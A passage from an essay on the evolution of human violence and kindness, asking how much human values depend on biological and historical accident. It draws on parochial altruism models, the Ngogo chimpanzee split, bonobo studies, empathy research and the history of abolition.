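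Fighters benefit personally when their side wins, but according to Choi and Bowles, their risk of dying far outweighs that benefit. The gain goes mainly to other parochial altruists, because wars happen between unequal groups and the side with more fighters wins. Helping among kin and partners evolved because its benefits likewise went mainly to other helpers, though with far less bloodshed.

The results depend on how much groups differ and how harshly winners treat losers. Larger groups and more migration make groups more alike, so there are fewer wars and fewer parochial altruists. Killing more of the losing side's civilians has the opposite effect. With the parameter for these killings set to 2.5, a 20-point difference in fighters is enough to kill half the losing group. The results depend much less on how much altruism harms the altruist and helps others.

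Choi and Bowles add that nobody has found the genes their model assumes, and that teaching can redirect or override human parochialism. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now consider the genetic interpretation of the model implausible. One objection is that the model's assumptions about how often groups fight, and what happens afterwards, reward fighters directly and make group members close kin. For instance, when one group's children fill another group's land, the new residents are bound to include many relatives. Choi and Bowles answer that people in the model choose mates at random and that migration keeps mixing the groups. This disagreement partly repeats the dispute over whether group selection is a form of kin selection.

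The model can also describe customs and preferences that change within a few generations. Böhm and colleagues tested this cultural interpretation in five studies with 1,121 participants. They measured altruism by how people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by how they divided it between a member of their own group and an outsider. Among 193 German football fans, both the more altruistic and the more parochial spent more on a game option that helped their own club's fans at the expense of the rival club's. The two measures had the same effects among 425 American Democrats and Republicans, but explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in spending on the harmful option.

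In four of the five studies, however, generous people were also more even-handed between groups. Of all the measurements, 43 per cent showed someone generous and impartial, and only 14 per cent showed someone generous with a mild bias towards their own group. The simulation does not strictly rule out this pattern, because it lets people inherit the two traits separately, but it does not support the idea that a person's kindness to insiders comes with hostility to outsiders.

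War and rivalry also seem to affect generosity towards one's own group and bias against outsiders differently. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who fight with neighbouring peoples, those living near the border were more generous to fellow Nyangatom than those living days away from it, but they were no more biased against the enemy, and nearly everyone in both places showed a mild bias. In the United States, people were more biased against another group when they saw more conflict between it and their own, but they were no more generous to their own. A person's parochialism can therefore vary with the outgroup, whereas in the simulation it is a single fixed trait.

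### The split at Ngogo

Chimpanzees also raid their neighbours, though they have no flags, religions or languages to tell friends from enemies. Males stay for life in the group where they were born, defend its territory together and sometimes kill males from other groups. In Kibale National Park in Uganda, chimpanzees have killed former companions, although researchers have usually explained such attacks as hostility to strangers.

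In *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (2026), Sandel, He and colleagues studied the Ngogo community, the largest known group of wild chimpanzees, with about 200 members. According to Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026), they used 30 years of population records, 24 years of observations of which males spent time together and ten years of location data. For years the community had contained two clusters, the Western and the Central, but 29 per cent of the animals changed cluster each year. Of the infants born between 2004 and 2014 that the researchers could test genetically, 44 per cent had parents from different clusters.

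On 24 June 2015, Sandel watched a Western party approach a Central one. Such parties normally mingled, but this time the Western chimpanzees went quiet and ran away, and the Central ones chased them, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*. The clusters then avoided each other for six weeks. The last infant with parents from both sides had been conceived that March. Western males began to patrol against the Central cluster in 2016, and the Central males did the same a year later. By 2018 there were two separate groups, with a border running through the middle of their formerly shared territory.

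Between 2018 and 2024, Western chimpanzees made 24 attacks and killed at least seven grown males and 17 infants of the Central group. The researchers saw 20 of these killings and inferred the other four. Another 14 adolescent and adult males disappeared from the Central group without any sign of illness, so the true number of killings may be much higher. The Western group started every lethal attack that the researchers recorded, even though it had only ten males over the age of twelve when the split was complete and the Central group had thirty.

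Sandel and colleagues suggest several reasons why the community broke up. It was unusually large, which may have made it hard for each male to maintain relationships with all the others, and males were competing for food and mates. Five adult males and a female had died in 2014, some of whom may have linked the clusters. A new male became the alpha in 2015. In 2017, a respiratory epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees, including one of the last Western males still on good terms with the Central side. Because the researchers had only one community to study, they can't say how much each of these factors mattered.

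They mainly argue that lethal conflict between groups does not require cultural markers such as ethnicity or religion, which many accounts of human war treat as its source. The evidence for this is strong in chimpanzees. Critics could object that researchers had been feeding the chimpanzees in the only earlier report of a similar split, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, but nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo. In UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, Sandel says that cultural markers might be secondary in humans too. This inference is weaker, because religion could still start wars among people even if broken friendships may be enough to start one among chimpanzees. Sandel also cautions against calling the conflict a civil war. Brooks, who wrote a commentary on the study, notes in Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a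 deadly 'civil war'* that bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, have no such lethal group conflicts.

The Ngogo raids also differ from the wars in Choi and Bowles's model, in which even a fighter on the winning side has a 14 per cent chance of dying. Several Western chimpanzees took part in each attack, which makes killing much safer for the attackers. They may also benefit from it. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that after earlier attacks by the undivided Ngogo community on its neighbours, its females gained territory and food, had more young and lost fewer of them. When a raid carries little risk and the raiders' own offspring benefit, selection can favour it without any altruism. If early human raids were mostly ambushes like these, Choi and Bowles have less altruism to explain.

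### How often our ancestors killed

The model also works only with a certain amount of war. In its warlike condition, 3.6 per cent of the population dies in war each generation. Choi and Bowles considered this modest, because an estimate from archaeology and studies of living foragers was more than three times as high. Other researchers think the real figure was much lower.

In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected data on more than four million deaths, covering 1,024 mammal species and about 600 human populations, and calculated the share caused by members of the same species. Closely related species tend to have similar shares, so a statistical model can predict a species' share from its place in the family tree. They predicted 2 per cent for humans, close to what they found for prehistoric bands and tribes. According to Pagel's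 commentary, *Lethal violence deep in the human lineage*, 2 per cent is about six times the figure for the average mammal.

In a society of 500 people where 15 die each year, a rate of 2 per cent would mean about one killing every three years, and most people would know of a case.

The rate has since changed. Verdú told the University of Granada that lethal violence rose greatly in societies ruled by chiefs and fell very low in more complex ones. So even if ancestry explains the original rate, social organisation can change it greatly.

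As Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) point out in *Origins of violence*, the 2 per cent figure combines infanticide, cannibalism and the killing of adults, so two species could have the same total even if males in one kill infants and males in the other ambush their neighbours. Majolo and colleagues separated these types in 100 kinds of group-living primates, including humans. Infanticide occurred in 65 per cent of them, killing of adults from other groups in 22 per cent, and killing of adults within the group in 19 per cent. Species with one of these types were more likely to have the others, but the correlations were moderate, at around 0.5, and uncertain. The data recorded whether each type of killing had ever occurred but not how often, so the ancestral rate of war, as distinct from all killing, remains unknown.

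In 2013, the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal events in 21 societies of mobile foragers. More than half involved only one killer. Almost two thirds resulted from accidents, disputes between families, executions within the group or personal motives, such as rivalry over a woman. They concluded that most killings in such societies are homicides and that war is the exception.

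Their count records the reasons for killings, but doesn't measure how likely a person was to be killed. In a band of 30 people, one murder per generation is a high rate. Nearly half the events came from one Australian people, the Tiwi. By the time anthropologists arrived, many foragers were living under colonial governments or beside stronger farming neighbours, either of which could have suppressed earlier wars or provoked new ones.

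Skeletons provide older evidence. Sala, Arsuaga and colleagues (2015), in *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene*, describe a skull from Spain, about 430,000 years old, with two similar fractures above the left eye from separate blows. This is good evidence of a killing, but one skull can't show how common killing was or whether groups were fighting. Graves of massacred people are clearer evidence, though many are from farming communities. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees*, which reports one such site, treats the idea of a non-violent past as disproved and the extent of violence among hunter-gatherers as still open. Skeletal evidence can understate violence, since an arrow in the stomach may leave no mark on bone, or overstate it, since archaeologists may pay special attention to burials with wounds.

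If all killings made up 2 per cent of deaths and roughly half of them occurred in fights between groups, war would account for about 1 per cent of deaths. That is less than a third of what the simulated population loses in its warlike condition, and the estimate Choi and Bowles relied on was above 10 per cent. Because these estimates differ by a factor of ten, the evidence can't show that war was frequent enough for their mechanism to shape human genes, though it does make a history with no killing at all very unlikely.

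### Executing bullies

Violence within groups raises a different problem, because people are in some ways unusually gentle. Strangers can sit side by side on a crowded bus for hours without a fight. In *Two Types of Aggression in Human Evolution* (2018), the primatologist Richard Wrangham explains how the same species can also carry out massacres. He distinguishes reactive aggression, an angry response meant to stop a threat or an insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned, often calm, and serves some further goal. He argues that humans have little reactive aggression and a great deal of proactive aggression compared with chimpanzees.

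The comparison across primates loosely fits this. Majolo and colleagues found little relation between how often a species engages in mild aggression, such as chases and bites, and whether its members kill each other. They also note that proactive aggression, which researchers think is low in other primates, favours the killing of adults. But they classified aggression by how much harm it did, which doesn't separate planned attacks from furious ones, because a furious attack can be just as deadly.

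Wrangham explains human gentleness with the execution hypothesis. Once people had language, men could agree in private to kill a bully who was stronger than any of them. Gintis's account of hunting weapons explains why they could do it at little risk. If coalitions did this over thousands of generations, hot-tempered men would have left fewer descendants and people would have become more docile. There are records of such killings among recent foragers, and the deaths in Fry and Söderberg's sample include executions.

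Even rare executions could have had a large effect. Suppose that in each generation a group kills the most aggressive 1 per cent of men before they have children. If aggressiveness follows a bell curve, this lowers the average among fathers by about 0.027 standard deviations, and the average among all parents by half as much, because mothers are unaffected. If children inherit 40 per cent of their parents' difference from the average, each generation would be about 0.005 standard deviations less aggressive than the last. At that rate, average aggressiveness would fall by one standard deviation in around 190 generations, or less than 5,000 years.

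The historical assumptions are harder to defend. Many bullies would have fathered children before anyone killed them. Coalitions may also have killed people for being unpopular or accused of witchcraft, which would have selected for traits other than an even temper. Wrangham cites physical changes that humans share with domesticated animals, such as smaller faces, but fossils can't show that executions caused them. Selection might also have favoured calm people because they made better partners or parents.

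If Wrangham is right, the process that made people gentle also favoured some of their most dangerous abilities. The people who killed a bully had to trust each other, keep a secret, and wait until he was asleep or alone. A bully who was patient and had allies would have been much harder to remove than one who lost his temper. Wrangham also thinks that fear of such coalitions made people anxious to conform and to appear good. Part of what a value learner would record as conscience might then have begun as this fear, although that would not make it less sincere now.

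### Revenge

Executions remove a danger. Revenge often comes too late to do that, and the avenger still takes a risk. The standard explanation is that revenge deters future attacks. Suppose that a thief gains 3 by stealing a household's grain, and the household loses 3. The owner can then burn down his hut, but she would lose another 1 and he would lose 5. Since burning the hut only adds to her losses from the robbery, a purely calculating owner would do nothing, and a thief who knew this would return. If he expects her to take revenge, he expects to lose 2 overall and stays away. Revenge therefore benefits the owner on average if it has more than a one in three chance of preventing another robbery.

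Anger can make the threat believable because an angry person doesn't stop to calculate. *Parochial reciprocity* (Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues, 2023) extends this reasoning to groups. Someone who strikes back for his group gives it a reputation for toughness, which protects everyone in it, and its members may reward him. But revenge can also start a feud. Columbus and colleagues quote a study of the Waorani of Ecuador, who were reluctant to live near the fiercest warriors because of the danger of return raids. This account predicts that people will attack groups that threaten them and leave harmless ones alone.

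Columbus and colleagues tested this with 973 American Democrats playing against Republicans in teams of three. Each player had 100 units of money and could keep each unit or give it to the team, which earned every member, including the giver, half a unit. A player could also spend a unit to give the team the same benefit and take half a unit from each Republican. In one version of the game, the Republicans could harm the Democrats in the same way, and in another their attempts had no effect.

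Players who cared more about their own side were no more likely to choose the harmful option. Players who expected the Republicans to attack were more likely to choose it, but only in the version where an attack could hurt them. By contrast, Böhm and colleagues found in a similar game that generosity to one's own side predicted slightly more harm. The experiment also involved only small sums of money, so its results may not apply to blood feuds. Still, it shows that a machine that observed only the harm would misread the players' motives, since many seem to have acted out of fear rather than hatred.

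A desire for revenge might have evolved because revenge deters attacks, but someone who wants revenge need not be trying to deter anyone. In the village, revenge on the dead man's copy would be useful if it discouraged others from breaking arms. The injured man's brother may want that revenge even if nobody else will ever find out, just as the neighbour still takes food to the dying man at night.

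### Violence as a duty and as a pleasure

The brother may also believe that doing nothing would be wrong. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence has moral motives, meaning that the people who commit it feel they ought to. In their account, people use violence to create, protect or restore the relationships they think they should have. A father beats a disobedient son to uphold authority, a clan avenges one killing with another to restore equality, and soldiers kill for the unity of their people. Fiske and Rai are describing what the attackers feel, and don't claim that such acts are right.

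The evidence for this theory comes from a very wide range of cases, including feuds, initiation rites, honour killings and wars, but much of it consists of what violent people and their societies say about the violence. Someone who kills for land has good reason to claim that the motive was justice. Almost any act of violence also affects some relationship, so it is difficult to say what would count against the theory. Its claim about "most" violence is therefore much less secure than the claim that a good deal of violence feels obligatory to those who commit it. The surveys showing that kin groups in many societies had a duty of vengeance directly support the second claim.

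Moral violence is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find a simple core in what people approve of. A man who kills his sister for the family's honour may be acting against his own wishes but in accordance with his acquired values. In that case, a learner could not set the killing aside as a failure to live up to his values, as it could if the cruelty came from selfishness or loss of control. He might reject the killing after long reflection and with better information, but that is a claim about his endorsed values, and observing him would not establish it.

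Some people hurt others because they like it. The psychologist Victor Nell proposed in *Cruelty's Rewards* (2006) that this pleasure grew out of predation. For a hunting animal, the struggles, cries and blood of its prey come just before a meal, so they could become rewarding in themselves. Nell suggests that humans later used that response in punishment, entertainment and war, and that public cruelty helped rulers display their power. His account connects many facts, but chimpanzees and wolves hunt without anything that clearly resembles torture, and nobody has shown that enjoying cruelty ever helped people have more children.

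Experiments have shown enjoyment of cruelty only in mild forms. Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus (2013) offered volunteers a choice of unpleasant tasks, one of which was to drop live bugs into a machine that appeared to grind them up but left them unharmed. People who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to pick that task, and those who did reported more pleasure the more bugs they thought they had killed. Killing insects in a laboratory is weak evidence about torture, and the study did not address evolution.

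Pleasure in cruelty may well be a by-product of selection for other traits. If revenge deters attackers, selection could make successful revenge satisfying. If that satisfaction is simple, people might also enjoy causing more suffering than deterrence requires, or hurting the innocent. The ability to imagine another person's feelings, which lets a mother comfort her child, also lets a torturer work out what will hurt most. This explanation does not require cruelty itself to have been an advantage. But it is just as hard to test as the claim that it was, and terror may sometimes have been useful to those who inflicted it. The account of revenge at least has a clear mechanism and some experimental support, but explanations of cruelty as entertainment are little more than conjecture.

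### The same abilities on both sides

People often kill from the same motives that lead them to help their neighbours. *Intergroup conflict*, the introduction to a collection of research on many species, reports evidence that oxytocin, a hormone that strengthens social bonds, also motivates animals to take part in conflicts with other groups. It also cites evidence that chimpanzees groom each other and share food before such conflicts, and that these ties help them fight together. *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (2021) describes how preferences and beliefs that promote cooperation within a group can intensify its conflicts with others.

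This evidence concerns how cooperation works now and does not show that war created it. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions shared child-rearing and the need to find food together as rival explanations for human cooperation. Loyalty might have evolved because it helped people raise children, and only later made them better at raiding.

Norm enforcement and planning can serve either purpose too. Villagers who shame a cheat may also shame a man who refuses to join a raid. The patience and foresight needed to dig a ditch are also useful for an ambush. A learner therefore couldn't infer from a short description of these abilities which of their uses people value. It would also need information about whom people regard as one of their own, which can change while the abilities stay the same. In 2015, males from both of the future Ngogo chimpanzee groups embraced for reassurance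 before advancing together on a neighbouring community. Four years later, Western males killed a Central male who had been their companion.

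## How much of human kindness depended on accident

With a different evolutionary history, people might have thought it right to kill former companions and even their own brothers. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

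Darwin also thought, seemingly in tension with this remark, that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human. He reasoned that hunger is strong for a while and then hard to recall, whereas attachment to companions is always present, so an animal that could remember abandoning a companion for a meal would regret it. A sufficiently intelligent bee would also feel regret, but because her instincts differ from ours, she might regret not killing her brother.

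Biological accidents could have changed human values by changing our inborn drives, and cultural accidents by changing what people with those drives learn to want and approve of. Darwin suggested that if humans were reared like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a duty to kill their brothers. Lillehammer, in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, notes that this example does not separate circumstances outside the individual from those inside. A human baby in an orphanage run like a hive would presumably still grow fond of the children around her. Making her feel a duty to kill her brothers would probably require changing the species as well as the upbringing.

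### Why bees kill their brothers

A honey bee colony contains one fertile queen, around ten thousand workers and several hundred drones, according to *Methods to estimate breeding values in honey bees*. The workers, who are all female, gather food and raise the young but normally do not reproduce. The drones are the queen's sons, and they do nothing except mate with queens from other colonies. Each drone dies as soon as he has mated. In cool climates, the workers throw out the remaining drones in autumn to starve or freeze.

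Hamilton's rule explains this as easily as it explains kindness to siblings. A drone that has missed the mating season will leave no offspring, so the benefit b of feeding him through the winter is almost zero. This means rb cannot exceed what the colony loses by giving him honey, however closely he is related to the workers.

Relatedness is also different in bees because males develop from unfertilised eggs and so have a mother but no father. If the queen mates only once, a worker's relatedness is 0.75 to a sister, 0.25 to a brother and 0.5 to her own son, as *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* explains. But honey bee queens mate with many males, with estimates in *Does Patriline Composition Change over a Honey Bee Queen's Lifetime?* ranging from 5 to more than 20. If ten males father equal shares of the workers, average relatedness falls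 to 0.3 between two workers and to 0.15 between a worker and another worker's son.

A worker therefore shares more genes with the queen's sons than with other workers' sons, and workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. Relatedness is one reason they do this, and *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes evidence for another, which is that the colony works more efficiently when workers don't reproduce. A bee that could think might regard eating her sister's egg much as a villager regards shaming a cheat.

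The philosopher Henry Sidgwick felt sure that such a bee, if she thought hard enough, would look for a milder way to control the population. In effect, he predicted that the values bees and humans endorse would grow closer, however much their drives differed. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls.

The writer Frances Cobbe feared that if morality had come from natural selection, it would be no more than the local prejudice of one small planet. Darwin answered that bees' instincts had evolved for the good of their community. Lillehammer objects that this defence would also commit Darwin to approving of infanticide wherever it benefited a community. The dispute is about whether people should trust moral beliefs that have an accidental origin, and it leaves open how accidental that origin was.

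### Wincing at someone else's pain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think human kindness depended a great deal on accident. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask why a person winces when someone else drops a rock on a toe. They guess that ancestral primates competed in groups and needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each primate could use its own similar brain as a template, so selection favoured the ability to run one's own mind as if one were somebody else. This process was not fully separate from the primate's own feelings, so when it imagined another's pain, it felt some pain too.

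Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a further shortcut broadened this sympathy. Friendship met a need for allies, and love for family and mates served other functions, but in humans these feelings blurred together into general goodwill. They attribute this to timing, because our ancestors needed the feelings before they were clever enough to reason explicitly about whom to help. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they formed large groups might instead have an instinct that one individual shares 50 per cent of their heredity and another 12.5 per cent, and never develop a kindness that could extend to just anyone.

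They call the account oversimplified and acknowledge that its roots may be older than primates. Some of its steps have much more evidence than others.

The use of one's own brain as a template has the best support. In 2004, Tania Singer and her colleagues scanned women's brains while the women or their partners received painful shocks to the hand. Parts of the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex responded in both cases. This overlap alone is weak evidence, because the same region can be involved in different processes. But in 2015, Markus Rütgen and his colleagues found that a placebo painkiller reduced both people's own pain and their empathy for another person's pain, and that a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids undid the effect. Feeling pain and responding to someone else's therefore seem to rely on some of the same brain processes.

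People can recognise pain in others without having felt it themselves. Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues studied people who have been unable to feel pain since birth. These participants judged pain from faces about as well as other people did, but they tended to underestimate it when they saw an injury without the victim's reaction.

The proposed origin in primate politics is more doubtful, because related responses occur in animals that have no such politics. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues showed in 2011 that rats will learn to open a door to free a trapped cage mate. Critics replied that the rats might just want company. In a later experiment, rats raised with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own, so the response depended on whom they had lived with rather than on genetic similarity. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that empathy began with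 mammalian parents, who had to notice when their young were cold, hungry or in danger. If he was right, the wince is less of an accident than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, since any species with helpless young would have a use for something similar.

Adam Smith and Alexander Bain argued that the sight of suffering revives memories of one's own, and that people help others to relieve their own discomfort. Darwin objected that a stranger's suffering should then revive the same memories as a friend's, yet people feel far more for those they love. In a 2010 experiment by Grit Hein, Singer and others, football fans' brains responded more strongly to a fellow supporter's pain than to a rival's, and fans with stronger responses were more willing to take on some of the pain themselves. Modelling other minds may explain how people know what someone else feels, but explaining why they care requires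 attachment or something like it.

Nobody has directly tested whether different kinds of love merged into general goodwill. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides found in 2007 that the longer people had lived with an older sibling in childhood, the more they did for that sibling. How much they did for a younger sibling depended most on whether they had seen their own mother care for the sibling as a newborn. This supports part of the idea, because both are crude cues of kinship that an unrelated child could also provide. But the study also suggests that people still have a separate response to siblings, which has not merged into a general fondness for others.

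Crude cues are also common in other species. Reed warblers feed young cuckoos, and honey bee workers mostly treat full sisters and half-sisters alike, although they are three times as closely related to full sisters. Natural selection may therefore usually produce kindness that extends to the wrong recipients. Humans would be unusual because their kindness extends so far and because many people, on reflection, are glad that it does.

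Yudkowsky and Soares add that a machine has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't predict human pain by imagining its own. It would have to learn about pain from the outside. A value learner might do this very accurately and still have no reaction like a person's wince at someone else's pain.

### On either side of the Congo River

No one can rerun human evolution, but comparing our two closest relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, is a partial substitute. The Congo River divided the population of their common ancestor, probably between one and two million years ago. Chimpanzees carry out lethal raids, as at Ngogo, but observers have never confirmed that a wild bonobo killed another. Recent measurements suggest a more complicated difference than the one people have often drawn between a violent species and a peaceful one.

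*Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. The bonobos were involved in an aggressive incident about once every four hours and the chimpanzees about once every eleven. For incidents with physical contact, such as hitting or biting, the bonobo rate was three times the chimpanzee rate. In both species, males who made more physical attacks also mated more with females likely to be fertile.

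Chimpanzee males had male allies in 13 per cent of their attacks, and bonobo males in 1 per cent. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that these alliances may explain why chimpanzees fight less often than bonobos. A male risks severe injury or death if his opponent can call on allies, and he may also need that opponent's help against neighbouring groups.

Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, compared 13 groups of bonobos with nine groups of chimpanzees in European zoos. They recorded 3,243 aggressive acts and found no overall difference between the species, though the evidence that the overall rates are equal was only weak to moderate. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, whereas male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive, and bonobo females attacked males more than chimpanzee females did.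 Groups within each species varied so much that two of the three most aggressive groups, and two of the three least aggressive, were bonobos. This variation may explain why field studies disagree. A comparison of wild groups at Wamba and Kalinzu, for example, found more physical aggression among male chimpanzees.

Bonobos and chimpanzees differ most in how they treat neighbouring groups, which zoo animals never meet. For *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (2023), Samuni and Surbeck watched two bonobo groups at Kokolopori for two years. According to Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups*, the groups met nearly 100 times and spent a fifth of the period together. A tenth of the more than 3,700 grooming interactions and 6 per cent of food shares were between members of different groups. Only 14 per cent of the bonobos who shared food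 with a partner from the other group got any back during the study. Chimpanzees share food only within their own group.

Bonobos from the two groups also attack together. Fifteen per cent of their alliances against a third bonobo included members of both groups. They don't seem entirely at ease with their neighbours either. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that meetings between bonobo groups raise aggression and levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Two groups also don't represent the whole species, since some other groups mix with their neighbours more often and some less.

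These results make it hard to place the two apes on a single scale of kindness. Bonobos may quarrel at least as much as chimpanzees, while killing less and sharing more with outsiders. An accident that made our ancestors more tolerant of their neighbours would not necessarily have made them gentler within their own groups.

Most explanations of the difference begin with food. Bonobo habitats have more fruit, and it is spread more evenly through the year. Bonobos also don't compete for it with gorillas, which live only on the chimpanzees' side of the river. Female bonobos can therefore stay together while they feed, which lets them form alliances. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* adds that better-fed females are fertile more often, so males have less reason to fight over each one. *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between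 bonobos and chimpanzees* suggests that this also gives males less reason to attack other groups in search of mates, and that groups able to forage together may have less need to defend a territory.

Field data support the part about alliances. The Max Planck Society's *Female bonobos keep males in check with solidarity* (2025) describes 30 years of records from six wild bonobo communities. Females won 1,099 of 1,786 conflicts with males, who are larger, and 85 per cent of the females' coalitions were against males. The females had come from different communities and were mostly unrelated. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Kjærland and colleagues, 2025) reports a violent attack by several females on a male of their own group. Even some of his close maternal relatives did nothing to help him.

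A popular further step is the self-domestication hypothesis, in which female bonobos preferred gentler males until the whole species became less aggressive. Researchers have proposed similar processes for humans, including Wrangham's execution hypothesis. Bryon and colleagues and Mouginot and colleagues both found male bonobos too aggressive to fit the bonobo version well. Their results don't refute the human version, but they weaken its best-known parallel.

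How much of the difference was accidental depends on which explanation is right. If plentiful food makes apes tolerant, tolerance should evolve wherever food is plentiful, and only the distribution of the food was luck. *The founder sociality hypothesis* instead traces bonobo tolerance partly to the early population that crossed the Congo River. If that is right, a single migration may have had lasting effects. Researchers can't tell these possibilities apart with only one river and two species to study.

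### Did abolition have to happen?

Evolution had produced essentially modern people long before anyone campaigned to end slavery. The change came from culture, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it depended on a particular religion, Christianity. Christians believed that one God had made all human beings and that foreigners had souls to save. These beliefs led them to send out missionaries, which helped Christianity spread, and also gave people a reason to see slaves as equals. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would like to believe that humanity would have reached universal concern by any route, but that history suggests otherwise.

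There is good evidence that religion mattered. Nine of the twelve men who founded the British committee against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers, and evangelical Christians led the campaign in Parliament. But Christians had owned slaves for most of the previous eighteen centuries and had quoted the Bible to defend the practice, as the historian David Brion Davis described in *The Problem of Slavery in Western Culture* (1966). The belief that all souls are equal before God was not enough to end slavery.

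Many people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the American Revolution gave them a political reason to act. It set off a quarrel about which side stood for liberty, and opposing slavery became a way for the British to demonstrate their virtue. The war also split the slaveholders of the Caribbean from those of the mainland colonies, who might otherwise have resisted abolition together. On Brown's account, if the colonies had stayed in the empire, a British campaign against slavery might have come much later or failed.

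Other historians look for causes that would have operated regardless of accident. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when its sugar colonies were declining and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and most historians now think the ban went against Britain's economic interests. Thomas Haskell proposed in the 1980s that markets had changed how people thought. In his account, merchants who made long-range promises learned to trace the remote effects of their actions, and so came to feel responsible for distant suffering. The Netherlands fits his theory poorly, because it was among the most commercial societies in Europe but had only a small antislavery movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies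 until 1863.

Enslaved people didn't need a doctrine to want freedom for themselves. In 1791 they rose against their owners in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, and C. L. R. James put their revolution at the centre of the story of abolition in *The Black Jacobins* (1938). France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon restored it in 1802, but the people of Saint-Domingue defeated his army and founded Haiti. Enslaved people have resisted wherever slavery has existed, so they would presumably resist in any rerun of history. But such resistance had rarely succeeded before Haiti, and a group that frees itself may still be willing to enslave others.

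Rulers outside Christendom sometimes restricted slavery too. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves in the year 9, though he repealed the ban within a few years. The Korean court freed more than 60,000 government slaves in 1801. The idea of concern for everyone is older than Christianity and arose several times, but none of the earlier traditions that taught it ended slavery. Followers of the Chinese philosopher Mozi argued for impartial care, Buddhists taught compassion for all sentient beings, and the Stoics regarded all people as fellow citizens.

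This evidence suggests that somebody was likely to think of universal concern, but that its legal adoption depended more on circumstances. The second conclusion is less certain because Britain used treaties and its navy to press other countries to follow it, which makes worldwide abolition close to a single event rather than many independent trials. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that modern societies are too young to show whether universal concern can last for centuries without a religion to support it.

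### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the history of life. He thought small early differences would lead to a completely different set of survivors, almost certainly without humans. If he was right, human kindness would seem to be as much an accident as the human species.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution keeps arriving at the same results. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. Sperm whales and elephants both live in groups of related females who protect each other's young, though their last common ancestor was a small animal that lived before the dinosaurs died out. If evolution ran again, it might produce no humans but still produce something that thinks and lives in groups.

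The argument for convergence is particularly strong for cooperation, because the problems are partly mathematical. Any animals that live together will have food to share, partners who might cheat and disputes that are dangerous to settle by fighting. The conditions under which helping spreads would apply equally to primates and to intelligent squid on another planet, provided that the squid reproduced, varied and affected each other's chances. Very different species have found similar solutions. In vampire bats, which can starve after two or three nights without blood, Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson found that past help predicted who fed whom better than kinship did. Worker bees suppress each other's selfish reproduction much as villagers suppress cheating. Curry's theory of morality as cooperation predicts rules about sharing and fighting in any intelligent social species, and Darwin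 expected such a species to have a conscience as well.

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell points out that a repeated result counts against Gould only if the lineages reached it independently. If two species inherited the same developmental machinery from a common ancestor, that machinery may have led both to the same outcome, and a replay of evolution without that ancestor might go differently. For this reason, many celebrated examples of convergence are weaker evidence than they look. But Powell thinks that some are independent enough to count, including the evolution of complex brains and image-forming senses in vertebrates, arthropods and the group that contains octopuses.

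Kindness does less well on Powell's test than cooperation. Bats, whales, elephants and apes are all mammals, which nurse their young and share bonding hormones such as oxytocin, so their affection for companions may partly be inherited from a common ancestor. Birds are better evidence because they evolved warm-bloodedness and much of their parental care separately. Insects evolved cooperation even more independently and practise it on an enormous scale, but nothing in their behaviour requires sympathy. Octopuses also evolved intelligence separately, but most live alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. Evolution has clearly repeated cooperative behaviour, but it is much less certain that it would again produce animals that care about each other.

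### Friends, strangers and other species

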